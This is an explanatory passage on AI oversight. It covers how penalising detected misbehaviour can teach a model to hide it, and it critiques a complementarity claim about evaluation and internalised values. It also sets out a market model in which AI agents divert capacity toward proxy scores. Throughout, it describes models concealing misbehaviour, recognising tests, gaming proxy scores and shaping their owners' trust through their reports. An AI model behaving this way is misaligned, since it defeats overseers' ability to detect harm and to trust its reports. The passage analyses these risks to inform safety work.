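The danger is greater when developers train directly against the misbehaviour they detect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 tasks out of 100, and its developer detects eight of the cases. Penalties reduce the detected cases from eight to 0.5 but do not affect the two hidden ones. Total misbehaviour falls by three quarters, but the share the developer detects falls from 80% to 20%. If the model also learned from the penalties to hide some of what it used to do openly, and hidden cases rose from two to five, total misbehaviour would still fall from 10 cases to 5.5, but the developer would detect only 9% of it.

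Penalties can reduce harm while making the remaining harm harder to find. The hidden cases may also be more serious. A held-out assessment that detects some of them is the developer's best chance of telling whether the model has improved or has learned to hide the harm.

Competition pushes developers to use such assessments in training. Redwood Research describes a developer who keeps finding signs of misalignment and must choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind rivals. Training against the signs is tempting because it makes them disappear. This argument is conceptual, and nobody knows how often penalising the signs leads a model to hide misalignment instead of behaving better.

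### Evaluation and internalised values

Overseers can also try to give a system values that lead it to do good work whether or not anyone evaluates it. Wang and Huang call this work and better evaluation "complements", and recommend that developers plan them together. Their Corollary 2 expresses the idea as

∂²L / ∂κ∂λ > 0

where L is the value that the developer loses through distorted effort, κ is the share of aspects of quality that nobody evaluates, and λ is the weight the system puts on its evaluation instead of on what the developer wants.

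The inequality means that weak evaluation and weak values make each other worse, but not that improving one makes improving the other more useful. For example, suppose a task has ten equally valuable aspects, each with square-root returns to effort, and the evaluation rewards each measured aspect at 0.8 of its value.

| Weight on the evaluation (λ) | Value lost when one aspect in ten is measured | Value lost when five are measured |
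|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 38% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Better evaluation helps a lot when the system mostly follows its score, but not at all when the system's goals already match the developer's. Wang and Huang correctly explain that better values help most when evaluation is poor. But they also argue that wider evaluation is especially valuable once a system has good values, which is the opposite of what their inequality implies.

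The inequality is stated without proof and doesn't hold everywhere. When λ is zero, the system does what the developer wants, and coverage makes no difference. When λ is 0.2, measuring more aspects slightly increases the loss because it draws more of the effort away from the ideal division. So the benefit of wider coverage at first falls as the system's values get worse, although the inequality requires it to rise.

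Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. A developer who can't observe unevaluated work, or whose model recognises the comparison as a test, can't tell whether an attempt to improve the model's values has succeeded. Better evaluation is therefore useful even for a system with excellent values, because it lets the developer find this out and safely grant more trust.

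### What markets can discipline

Firms lose money when their AI agents pursue scores instead of doing useful work, so competition might correct the problem without oversight. Pinter examines this possibility in a model where each agent values both its firm's profit and a proxy score. If agents everywhere divert more computing capacity to the proxy, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want to hire fewer people and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

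This discipline weakens when widespread diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. The same economy can then settle at very different levels of diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, agents might divert about 3% or about 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do. But only a low-diversion outcome is possible under the central values that AI models guessed for Pinter.

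Rising wages can also undo part of what overseers achieve. If every firm spends more on verifying its agents' work, the agents do more useful work, so firms want more labour and wages rise. That makes useful AI work less profitable and restores some of the incentive to divert. Pinter finds that more verification alone doesn't necessarily leave people better off. A small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make them better off.

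In Pinter's model, owners know what their agents want and never misjudge them, but can't control how the agents use the capacity. Falling wages therefore restrain an agent only as far as it cares about profit, and they don't correct an owner whose trust the agent has shaped. Pinter leaves open whether firms could impose more discipline by switching between competing AI providers. If firms can observe the quality of the work, switching rewards the providers whose agents earn trust. If they see only the agents' reports, it may reward the providers whose agents are best at shaping trust.
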